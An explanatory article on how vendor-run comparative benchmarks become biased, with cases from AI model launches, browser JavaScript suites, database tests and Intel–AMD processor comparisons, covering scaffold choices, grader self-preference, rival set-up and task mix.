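# Vendor-conducted comparative benchmarks and their record of bias

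## What a vendor comparison is and how its bias is measured

A vendor comparison is a published test of a firm's product against its rivals' products, where the firm itself ran, commissioned, designed or compiled the test. Makers of processors, databases, web browsers and AI models publish these comparisons, often on the day they release a product. Most of them rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule that gives each product a numerical score. The word comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove that held a levelling rod for measuring heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

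The baseline is the rival or older product that a firm compares with its own. Differences between percentage scores are measured in percentage points, so 75% is 5 percentage points above 70%. An independent test is run by a body that neither makes nor sells any of the products tested.

Many of the best-known disputes concern four kinds of benchmark. Computer makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) in 1988, and its suites became the usual benchmarks for processors. Those of the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), also founded in 1988, serve the same purpose for databases. Browser makers wrote their own speed tests, including Apple's SunSpider (2007) and Google's Octane (2012), before Apple, Google and Mozilla cooperated on Speedometer 3 (2024). Public leaderboards of AI models multiplied after Chatbot Arena began ranking chatbots by users' votes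 in 2023.

### The choices behind one number

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched the AI model GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The score reflects how few actions a player needs compared with human testers. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists scores of 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, from its competitor Anthropic.

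ARC Prize, the foundation that owns the benchmark, had also run Astra. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. A scaffold (AI firms often say "harness") is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. ARC Prize's standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The alternative uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

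Astra scored 99.9% using the scaffold with OpenAI's memory features, while Sol scored 7.8% using the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the mismatch and acknowledged that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison. With the standard scaffold on both sides, Astra leads by 54.9 points, which is still a very large improvement but more than a third smaller than the advertised lead of 92.1 points.

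The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, was another choice besides the scaffold. OpenAI states below its table that scores are "the maximum at any effort". ARC Prize tried six effort settings. They made little difference with OpenAI's memory features, where Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, but a large difference on the standard scaffold, where it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%.

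Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is just as sensitive to the set-up. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents, which develops an open-source toolkit for AI agents, reports that the same model completed every level with its scaffold. Strands Agents has a product to promote too, and it appears to have used the 25 public practice games, whereas ARC Prize's figures for Astra come from a set that is not fully public. Its result therefore cannot simply replace the 30.2%, but it does make that figure a poor guide to what Opus 5 can do with better software around it.

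OpenAI disclosed its change of scaffold in a footnote, and ARC Prize confirmed the 99.9% score. The comparison is still flawed because the two scores, though accurate, measure different things.

### Who runs which product

A firm may run both its own product and its rival's. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used another of its own models, GPT-5.4, as the grader. A grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an answer counts as correct or better. Running both products makes identical conditions possible, but it also lets the firm choose its rival's settings.

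A firm can save money by testing only its own product and copying its rivals' scores from elsewhere. Google does this by default in *Model Evaluation* (2026), its methods note for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores for other companies' models come from those companies unless otherwise noted. This at least gives a rival's model the score its maker chose to publish. But the companies may have used different scaffolds, prompts or numbers of attempts, and a copied score can be out of date.

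Some firms pay a testing company to run the comparison, as Intel did in 2018 when it hired Principled Technologies to compare its Core i9-9900K processor with AMD's chips. Such tests are not fully independent, because the client usually decides what to compare and may control publication.

A firm can also write the benchmark itself. Eight rows of OpenAI's Astra table are labeled "internal", and four of those compare Astra only with OpenAI's previous model. Outsiders may have little information about such benchmarks. Forlini reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked up the internal hallucination benchmark in OpenAI's technical documentation and found that the documentation omitted even the number of test items.

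In the remaining arrangement, the firm enters a leaderboard that someone else runs. OpenAI's table includes the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The result there is much less flattering, with Astra at 61.2, Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also puts Astra level with its predecessor. The index is an independent test, but OpenAI's table is still a vendor comparison because OpenAI decided which leaderboards to include and which results to put in the headline.

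One table often combines these arrangements. In Google's table for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google ran every model itself on MRCR v2, a long-document test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it ran the Gemini models and took the rivals' scores from the public leaderboard. The Toolathlon team ran the Gemini models on its own benchmark for Google. Readers therefore have to check who ran the test for each row, and sometimes for each cell.

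### Why firms publish comparisons and buyers still need them

High scores bring in customers and help to recruit engineers, according to Forlini, who adds that confusion over the figures could also affect investors. High scores also make easy headlines, and these rewards are large enough to justify substantial spending. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark. Engineers also use benchmarks during development to see whether a change has helped, so they may have spent months trying to raise the score that the vendor later advertises.

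Buyers sometimes have to rely on vendor comparisons because independent results are not always available in time. The vendor has the product first, and even on launch day OpenAI gave Astra only to a limited set of organisations. Some versions never go on general sale. For example, OpenAI ran several cybersecurity tests on Astra without the safeguards that ordinary customers get, and most outsiders could not have run those tests.

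Access to a model can remain a problem for independent testers after its release. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate that model. Anthropic's safeguards could route a request to a less capable model under the same name, and testers could not easily tell which model had answered. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the substitution rate was 100%.

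The vendor also tends to know best how to run its own product. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's staff examined its games and found that the standard scaffold was partly responsible. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products retain the reasoning and condense the history as standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that using both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

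This is a good argument, and ARC Prize now publishes results from both scaffolds. Someone who will use the model through OpenAI's tools learns more from the scaffold with memory, while someone ranking models from several companies needs the common one. But the argument applies to the baseline too. OpenAI had shown in July that the standard scaffold held Sol back, yet in September it still compared Sol's standard-scaffold score with Astra's improved one.

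### Noise, error, tuning and deception

A published score can be wrong for four different reasons. The simplest is random noise, because the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vellum, an AI software company that reproduced Anthropic's launch table, gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work. If each of two models has a standard error of 4 points, the standard error of the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. A lead would need to be about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, although comparing the models task by task can often detect smaller differences. Noise alone could therefore explain why Anthropic published 24.7% for Claude Fable 5 on this test and OpenAI published 21.4% for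 the same model.

Unlike noise, which raises scores as often as it lowers them, bias shifts them in one direction, and it can arise without bad intent. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it reported 86.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, traced the GPT-4 figures to OpenAI's original announcement of March 2023. By the time Opus launched, OpenAI was offering a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Using the older figures was an honest error that favoured Anthropic. Chan does not think the company acted unreasonably, since OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new results.

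Benchmark-specific optimisation, a change that improves a product on a known test much more than in ordinary use, is harder to classify. The product does achieve the score, which is misleading only as a sign of how the product will perform elsewhere. OpenAI denies having done this with its ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, and its everyday products use the same settings, which supports the denial. The Strands Agents scaffold looks closer to benchmark-specific optimisation. It runs on a general toolkit, but the code around the toolkit stores each game board in a file and prompts the model for a list of moves in a format made for these games.

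Deception means publishing a figure knowing it will mislead. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had raised the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results. Chan considers outright fraud rare, and outsiders can seldom establish intent from the numbers alone. For example, Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra launch post and found that the model's hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% and back, while a mathematics score for Claude Fable 5.1 had fallen from 87.8% to 78% and then risen to 83%. Other edits raised Anthropic's scores. Either hurried correction or a search for better-looking numbers could explain these changes.

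How to detect or correct a misleading vendor comparison depends on what made it misleading. More runs reduce noise, and an outside check can catch an honest mistake. Tuning shows up only on tasks the vendor could not prepare for, and proving deception generally requires internal records.

### When bias changes the ranking

The size of a bias is a poor predictor of the harm it does. In the invented scores below, "fair" means the result of a test with no bias on either side.

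| Case | Vendor's product: fair → published | Rival: fair → published | Vendor's lead: fair → published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bias, same ranking | 70% → 80% | 60% → 60% | 10 → 20 points |
| Small bias, ranking reversed | 70% → 72% | 71% → 70% | −1 → 2 points |
| Equal bias on both sides | 70% → 80% | 60% → 70% | 10 → 10 points |

The published lead equals the fair lead plus the bias in the vendor's score minus the bias in the rival's score. In the first row, a ten-point exaggeration still leaves the better product ahead. In the second, adding two points to one product's score and taking one point from the other's puts the worse product ahead. Only the second row would mislead a buyer choosing between the two products, but the first and third would mislead a buyer who needs a product that succeeds at least 75% of the time.

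Narrow leads are common in AI. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that the Claude result leaves out nine tasks that a fallback model had handled. Whether those tasks could affect the order depends on how many tasks there are in total and how Fable would have done on those nine. On a different set of tests, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

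### The reporting gap

Nobody can observe the "fair" scores in the table directly, so the nearest practical measure of bias is the reporting gap, which is the vendor's published score minus the score an independent tester obtains for the same product on the same benchmark. If a vendor publishes 80% and the tester obtains 74%, the gap is 6 percentage points. The research group Epoch AI compares developers' own figures for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, with the results of its own standardised runs.

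The reporting gap depends on how the tester runs the product. Astra's gap is 37.2 points against ARC Prize's run with its standard scaffold and zero against its run with OpenAI's memory features, so a gap means little unless the tester's set-up is known. A comparison can also be unfair even if every product's gap is zero. An outsider could reproduce Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% exactly, and the two scores would still come from different scaffolds. The gap also does not account for benchmarks that the vendor ran but left out of its table.

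The most serious flaw in the reporting gap is that it does not detect tuning to a benchmark. Suppose a product would score 70% on new tasks but scores 80% on a benchmark its makers have prepared it for. The vendor publishes 80%, an independent tester runs the same benchmark and also gets 80%, and the reporting gap is zero even though both scores are inflated by 10 points. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers, or close copies of them, in an AI model's training data, has the same effect because it inflates the score no matter who runs the test. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that results deserve only limited trust when a model may have been exposed to the questions, and has begun a trial in which outside testers use confidential questions inside a cryptographically sealed environment.

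OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives an example of the alternative, a test on new material. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, a result that rerunning the original benchmark would not have produced. The 61-point drop does not measure contamination, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI warns that some may not be exploitable at all under the test's conditions.

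## Choosing the test and the grader

Firms can't prepare for the questions in a new benchmark, but somebody still has to choose its tasks. Most products are better at some kinds of work than at others, so the mix of tasks can determine which product wins. Suppose product A solves 80% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, while product B solves 60% of each. If *w* is the share of short tasks in the benchmark, A scores 80*w* + 50(1 − *w*), or 50 + 30*w* percent, and B scores 60% whatever the mix. A therefore wins when short tasks make up more than a third of the benchmark. If half the tasks are short, A leads by 5 points, and if a fifth are short, B leads by 4. The reporting gap would be zero for both versions of the benchmark.

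### Browser makers and their own suites

Around 2010, browser makers competed on how fast their browsers ran JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages, and Apple, Google and Mozilla each had their own benchmarks. Apple's WebKit team, which develops Safari's browser engine, created SunSpider. Google's Octane grew out of its earlier V8 suite, which shares its name with Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had Dromaeo and later Kraken, which focuses on tasks such as audio and image processing.

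Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer competed with all three, reviewed the common suites in 2010. According to Microsoft's *Performance*, SunSpider's 26 tests used less than 10% of the functions JavaScript offers, and many looped through the same code thousands of times. Microsoft thought this favoured some engine designs over others but did not say which. Heavy repetition suits an engine that spends time up front optimising code that is likely to run again.

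Google designed the V8 suite to help its engineers tune their own engine. It concentrates on heavy computation such as cryptography and ray tracing, and Google generated some of the programs automatically from tests in Scheme, a language whose programmers write quite differently from web developers. Microsoft had more praise for Dromaeo, which also measures how quickly a browser can change the contents of a page. A firm that develops its engine against its own suite will usually do well on it, even if nobody rigged the tests, because its engineers have already removed the delays that the suite exposes.

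Microsoft was not neutral either. In the same article, it defended three of its own graphics demonstrations, which reviewers had begun to treat as benchmarks. They showed images flying around the screen, a tank of animated fish and a spinning colour wheel. Microsoft said it had never meant the flying images as a benchmark, but it called all three representative of how developers built websites or soon would. A spinning colour wheel does not obviously resemble ordinary browsing more closely than SunSpider does.

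A more thorough criticism came from inside Mozilla. Nicholas Nethercote, who had worked on Firefox for more than five years, borrowed a ranking of test types from John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture. From best to worst, it runs:

1. real applications
2. modified applications, for example without disk and network access, so that only the processor matters
3. kernels, which are key fragments of real applications
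4. toy programs, such as one that finds prime numbers
5. synthetic code, which imitates a typical mix of operations but does no useful work

Nethercote would have allowed only the top two types. Six or seven of Octane's programs met that standard, and Nethercote could think of none in any other suite that did, including Mozilla's own Kraken. Nethercote deserves more trust here than Microsoft does, having marked down an employer's suite and given some credit to a rival's. Octane still drew criticism because its points system was opaque and its scores varied more between runs than those of suites that report only times.

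Nethercote thought bad benchmarks hurt users because they took engineers' time away from improving real pages. Nethercote proposed a suite that all the major browser makers would own jointly, with public submissions and changes perhaps once a year. The suite would group tests by application, such as games or office work, because tests of a single browser component tend to be artificial. Browser makers eventually adopted joint ownership with Speedometer 3, after Google had retired Octane.

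### Benchmarks from AI companies

AI companies also write benchmarks and test their own models on them, but in three recent cases a rival's model came first. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional office work. Amazon (2026) launched its model Ergo on December 1 with results from AI SWE, a software-engineering test based on work in Amazon's businesses. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a test of whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI model's changes. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own models, the SWE series.

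| Benchmark | Who wrote the tasks | How grading worked | First place | Author's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI) | Professionals whom OpenAI recruited | Other professionals compared unlabelled work | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% | GPT-5, second |
| AI SWE (Amazon) | Amazon, from its own businesses | Share of tasks solved at the first attempt | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.3% | Ergo, 65.4%, fourth of 13 |
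| FrontierCode 2.0 (Cognition) | Maintainers of open-source projects | Weighted checklist, with zero for failing an essential item | Claude Opus 5.5, 45.5% | SWE-2, 23.9%, sixth of eight |

News outlets accurately reported that OpenAI's own test had put a competitor first. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives the same order as the table. Graders considered 47.6% of Claude's work at least as good as a human professional's.

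OpenAI made some effort to grade fairly. Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. But graders could sometimes guess where the work came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

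The mix of tasks still mattered a great deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) breaks the results down by file format. On plain text, GPT-5 had a win rate of 22% and Claude 14%, but Claude's rate rose to between 45% and 48% on PDF, Excel and PowerPoint files. If OpenAI had limited GDPval to plain text, as many older benchmarks do, its own model would have finished ahead of Claude. The choice of grader mattered too. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so graders who checked only the facts might have preferred GPT-5.

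Amazon's results are harder to interpret. Ergo is an open-weight model, which customers can download and run themselves, and Amazon mainly compares it with seven other open-weight models. Ergo leads this group on all three of Amazon's internal tests but on only one of nine public benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, leads on the other eight. Ergo is 6.8 points ahead of Kimi on the internal AI SWE test but 17.1 points behind it on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0.

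Amazon considers its internal tests the most objective of the set because it keeps their data out of training. Sources' *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet* (2025) quotes Rohit Prasad, one of Amazon's AI executives, making a similar argument a year earlier. Prasad said that none of the public benchmarks was "real" and that a proper comparison would need hidden tests and the same training data for every model. Amazon's tests meet only the first condition.

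Kimi's developers may have tuned it to the public benchmarks, in which case its lead would shrink on unfamiliar tasks. Ergo's developers may also have designed it with Amazon's kind of work in mind, which would help it on Amazon's tasks even if it had never seen the answers. The closed models' scores give some support to the idea that public benchmarks overstate how well open-weight models perform. On the public test DeepSWE, Ergo beats Opus 5.5 by 2.9 points and Kimi beats Opus by 6.6. On Amazon's private test, AI SWE, Ergo trails Opus by 19.9 points and Kimi trails Opus by 26.7. A test built purely to promote Ergo is unlikely to have put it so far behind Opus. But because Amazon's tasks are private, outsiders cannot find out how much of Ergo's lead over Kimi comes from familiarity with the work. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports an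 outside ranking that places Ergo fourth among open models, though the ranking may cover a different set of rivals.

Cognition gave up more control than Amazon did. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, working from projects they maintain. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that these developers also decide what counts as an acceptable change, although a Cognition researcher reviews every task. Cognition also has some influence over the software used to run the models. For version 1.1, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists Cognition's own Devin among those programs.

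Cognition's SWE-2 came third of eight on version 1.1, with 50.0%, but dropped to sixth on version 2.0. The new version uses 55% more projects, requires larger changes and has 43% more essential conditions. SWE-2 lost 26.1 points between versions, while Opus 5.5 lost 9.1. Cognition may have fitted SWE-2 to the older version, but Kimi K3, from another company, lost 26.5 points, so harder tasks may hurt weaker models more. Either way, Cognition gave up a test that made its model look competitive for one that did not. However, Cognition has an interest in low scores, because it presents the benchmark as evidence that AI models still misread what programmers want and sells a product that it says will help.

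### Choosing what counts as winning

Publishing a loss is good evidence that a firm did not crudely rig the tasks, but the firm can still emphasize a measure on which it wins. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo completed AI SWE tasks about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 at a tenth of the cost. Ergo cost $1.41 per task on average, which implies about $14.10 for Opus.

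These costs are per attempt, including failed attempts. Dividing by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task, which is $2.16 for Ergo (1.41 / 0.654) and about $16.50 for Opus (14.10 / 0.853). By this measure, Ergo is between seven and eight times cheaper than Opus, rather than ten. Kimi costs $1.58 per attempt and $2.70 per solved task, so the same correction raises Ergo's saving over Kimi from about 11% to 20%.

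The Rundown AI advises buyers to count retries and human review too, which could change the conclusion. If an engineer has to repair every failed task by hand, Opus costs $12.69 more per attempt but fails on 19.9 fewer tasks per hundred, so it becomes the cheaper choice once a repair costs more than 12.69 / 0.199, or about $64. Amazon's cost claim is useful mainly to buyers who can detect failures cheaply.

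When a benchmark combines several measures, its author also decides how much each one counts. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) ranked 18 models by how formulaic their writing was. Slashy, the company where the researchers did the work, had no model of its own in the test. Their score gives 35% of the weight to excess length, 30% to repeated openings, 20% to uniform paragraphs and 15% to stock phrases. When they tried 500 random sets of weights, none reproduced the full ranking. Mistral Large had the worst score in 97% of the trials, but Kimi K2.6, the overall winner, had the best score in only 58%.

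Slashy's website ranks the same models with a different formula, in which visitors' votes count for 40%. The correlation between this ranking and the paper's is 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Muse Spark 1.1 ranks first on the website and seventeenth in the paper. Slashy had nothing to gain from either order, but a vendor with a model in the list could have calculated both rankings and published the one that placed its model higher.

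Authors must also decide how to score failed responses. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), which tested eleven AI systems on 128 office tasks for the company Iterate.ai, found that excluding failures changed the ranking. For example, a system that responds to 90 of 100 tasks and gets 72 right would score 80% if failures are excluded and 72% if they count. A rival that responds to every task and gets 75 right would score 75% either way, so the choice of rule would determine which system ranks higher.

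Stenstrom and colleagues also found that four of their seven groups of tasks no longer separated the strongest systems. Almost all the spread in scores came from database work and from questions that combined several spreadsheet tabs. In such a benchmark, adding or removing a few database tasks can affect the ranking more than replacing an entire group that every system handles well.

### AI models as test writers and graders

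Expert graders are slow and expensive, so firms often use AI models to grade instead, and some also use models to write the questions. OpenAI trained an automated grader for its GDPval benchmark that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader came close to the experts' own rate, but average agreement does not measure whether its mistakes favour one company's models.

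Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, looked for this kind of self-preference in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Four of the five researchers worked at Google. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations. The table gives the average rank of each model's translations, where 1 is best.

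| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test, and Claude came last on the other two. Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on its rivals' tests. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2, or −0.55, so it ranked about half a place higher on its own test. The figures for GPT and Gemini are −0.29 and −0.26.

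To separate the effect of writing the texts from that of grading, the researchers used an unrelated translation-scoring program as the grader. GPT's self-preference fell only slightly, to −0.24, which suggests that most of its advantage came from the texts. Claude's fell to −0.09, so most of its advantage came from grading its own work. The models seem to have written narrow, repetitive text in languages they handled poorly. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts, ten or more four-word sequences were repeats, and a model translated its own garbled text better than rival models did. Using only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias.

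Self-preference was much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. The researchers repeated the experiment with open-ended chat questions and describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT still placed itself about 0.2 of a rank too high in both languages, about as much as in Bemba. No humans judged which translations were best in these tests. The researchers treated the rivals' average as the truth, and the rivals may be biased too. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about OpenAI's use of GPT-5.4 to grade its own models against Claude on HealthBench Professional.

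Chen and Liu (2026) found no significant advantage for models on their own vendor's questions. Their benchmark, *SemVerBench*, has 240 yes-or-no questions about whether a software version satisfies a rule, such as whether version 1.0.5 counts as ">1". Sixty questions came from official test suites, and Claude, GPT and Gemini each proposed another 60. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and used two independent programs to determine the correct ones, keeping a question only if both programs agreed.

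GPT-4.1 had the largest apparent advantage, scoring 84.4% on questions written by GPT and 74.4% on those written by Claude and Gemini. A gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Gemini did significantly worse on its own questions, scoring 70.0% on them and 83.9% on the others.

The absence of an AI grader probably explains much of the difference between the studies. When a program calculates the right answer, a familiar style cannot raise a model's score, and questions about version numbers leave little room for style anyway. Chen and Liu also asked for difficult questions, which may have made the models less likely to propose ones they could answer easily.

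But SemVerBench could also have missed a real bias. With 60 questions from a model's own vendor, 120 from the others, and scores of around 78%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.78 × 0.22 × (1/60 + 1/120)), or about 6.5 points, so an advantage of less than about 13 points would not count as significant. Five of the six models did score higher on their own vendor's questions. The comparison also mixes self-preference with difficulty, because Gemini may have written harder questions than the others. It would be better to check whether GPT's lead over its rivals grows when GPT writes the questions, since a question that is hard for every model would not affect that result.

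## Setting up the rival product

After choosing a test, a firm has to decide how to configure the rival product. Its engineers know which settings matter in their own product, but they may never have used the rival's outside this comparison. They also have little reason to learn, because every improvement they make to the rival's performance shrinks the lead they can advertise. Carl Olofson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told SiliconANGLE (2021) that a vendor testing alone "invariably configures the test" to suit its own product. Olofson's view may be too cynical, but a firm that tunes its own product carefully and leaves the rival's at its default settings will produce the same bias without meaning to.

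To test a rival's product, the vendor has to choose which version, hardware, settings and price tier to use. It can avoid most of this work by copying a score from another source.

### How much the set-up can matter

In *Fair Benchmarking Considered Difficult* (2018), Raasveldt, Holanda and colleagues measured the effect of such choices with deliberately unfair tests. They worked at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. All their timings come from one desktop computer running the smallest standard size of TPC-H, a set of business questions put to a database. They limited every database to a single processor thread and reported the median time.

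Researchers ran the first TPC-H query on three databases. MariaDB took 12.18 seconds, PostgreSQL 9.73 and SQLite 8.19. MariaDB was slow at processing exact decimals, and when the researchers stored its numbers in approximate floating-point form instead, it took 4.70 seconds and became the fastest of the three. The TPC-H rules allow both formats, so a firm selling SQLite could have published the 12.18-second result without breaking them.

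| Change to the set-up | Time before → after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MariaDB: exact decimals → floating-point numbers | 12.18 → 4.70 s | 2.6 |
| MonetDB: ordinary build → optimised build | 1.58 → 0.87 s | 1.8 |
| PostgreSQL: poorer → better configuration | 0.47 → 0.27 s | 1.7 |
| MonetDB → program written for one question | 0.87 → 0.03 s | 29 |

In the second and third rows, the researchers compared a database with itself, so a fair test would have shown no difference. The slow build of MonetDB contains checks that scan whole columns to help its developers find bugs. Anyone who builds MonetDB from source code gets these checks unless they ask for an optimised version, so an outsider could easily include them by accident.

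The last row compares MonetDB, which has to answer any query, handle updates and serve several users at once, with a 0.03-second program that only answers one query. Start-ups and researchers are especially likely to make this mistake because they often have a fast prototype to compare with a finished product. The prototype will lose part of its lead once it has to do everything the older product does.

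Raasveldt and colleagues describe several other problems without giving timings. A database usually answers faster the second time because the data is already in memory, so a first run of one product is not comparable with a second run of another. Restarting the database does not fully clear that data from memory, since the operating system keeps its own copy of recently used data. Testers also tend to leave out the time it takes to load the data and build indexes, which favours a product that prepares slowly and answers quickly. A program can also be fast because a bug makes it skip some of the data, and testers who check only the time will not notice.

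These examples were chosen to be striking, and they cannot show how often real comparisons go wrong. But the researchers also cite Purohith and colleagues, who found that a single setting changed SQLite's speed by a factor of 28. Purohith and colleagues surveyed 16 papers that used SQLite, and none reported the settings needed to interpret the results.

### Version and hardware

Choosing the right version of a rival product is difficult because firms keep updating their products. Anthropic's Claude 3 launch compared Opus with old GPT-4 scores, which gave Opus some very large leads, such as 84.9% to 67% on HumanEval, a programming test. Anthropic noted in a footnote that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that the higher scores came from using the newer GPT-4 Turbo, not from special prompting. Chan still found Opus slightly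 better in everyday use, so the old scores exaggerated Anthropic's lead but may still have put the right model first.

Sometimes the right version is no longer available. Chan gives the example of code-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model that outsiders can no longer test. A firm then has to use an old score or a different model, and should state which it used.

Hardware matters most when a benchmark measures how many requests a product can handle, because a customer can usually handle more by renting more machines. In June 2026 the data-analysis company Databricks presented a fast new database service called Reyden. The keynote included a chart on which a competitor, ClickHouse, "crashed" between 1,200 and 1,500 queries per second. Databricks did not disclose how much hardware it had given ClickHouse.

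In *Benchmarks and Obscurantism*, ClickHouse's product manager, melvyn (2026), tried to reproduce the failure. One machine with 30 virtual processors handled about 420 queries per second, with 90% answered in under a second. Above that rate, queries queued until the software began to reject new ones, but it did not crash. With 30 to 40 machines, ClickHouse handled 15,000 queries per second. From the single-machine rate, melvyn estimated that Databricks had used about three machines.

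That estimate assumes that Databricks used similar machines and settings, and melvyn has a product to defend. Databricks had also not given melvyn access to Reyden, so the rerun cannot show which service is faster for the money. It does show that the failure point on the chart depended largely on the choice of how much hardware to rent. Snowflake's *Why Real Workload Performance is the Metric that Matters* makes a similar complaint about a Databricks chart, saying that Databricks tested Snowflake without the feature that adds machines as demand grows.

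### Two processor comparisons

In October 2018, shortly before the Core i9-9900K went on sale, Principled Technologies published a comparison of gaming performance that Intel had commissioned. One of the AMD processors in it was the Ryzen 7 2700X, which has eight cores, the units that carry out a processor's work. Principled Technologies switched on Game Mode, a setting in AMD's own software that turned off half of the 2700X's cores. AMD had designed the setting mainly for its much larger Threadripper chips, although the name makes it sound ideal for a gaming test.

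Principled Technologies also gave the Intel chip a large cooler from another manufacturer and left the 2700X with the one AMD supplies in the box. Better cooling can let a processor hold a higher speed for longer. Intel sold the 9900K without a cooler, so the testers had to buy one, but they could have put the same model on both chips.

Reviewers found these problems quickly because Principled Technologies had published its procedure in detail. Reviewers who had the Intel chip could not yet publish their results, so for several days few figures were available besides the commissioned ones. Principled Technologies then retested the 2700X with all eight cores on. AMD's results improved and Intel's lead shrank, although the 9900K was still faster in games. The error looks more like unfamiliarity with AMD's software than sabotage, since a dishonest tester would have had little reason to document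 it.

In an earlier case, the bias was inside the test programs, so identical hardware and settings would not have removed it. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. Intel sells processors and also makes a compiler, which can put several versions of the same routine into one program. When the program starts, it checks which processor it is running on and picks a version. The faster versions used instructions that process several numbers at once. AMD's chips supported many of these instructions too, but the program also checked for Intel's name and could give another maker's chip a slower version.

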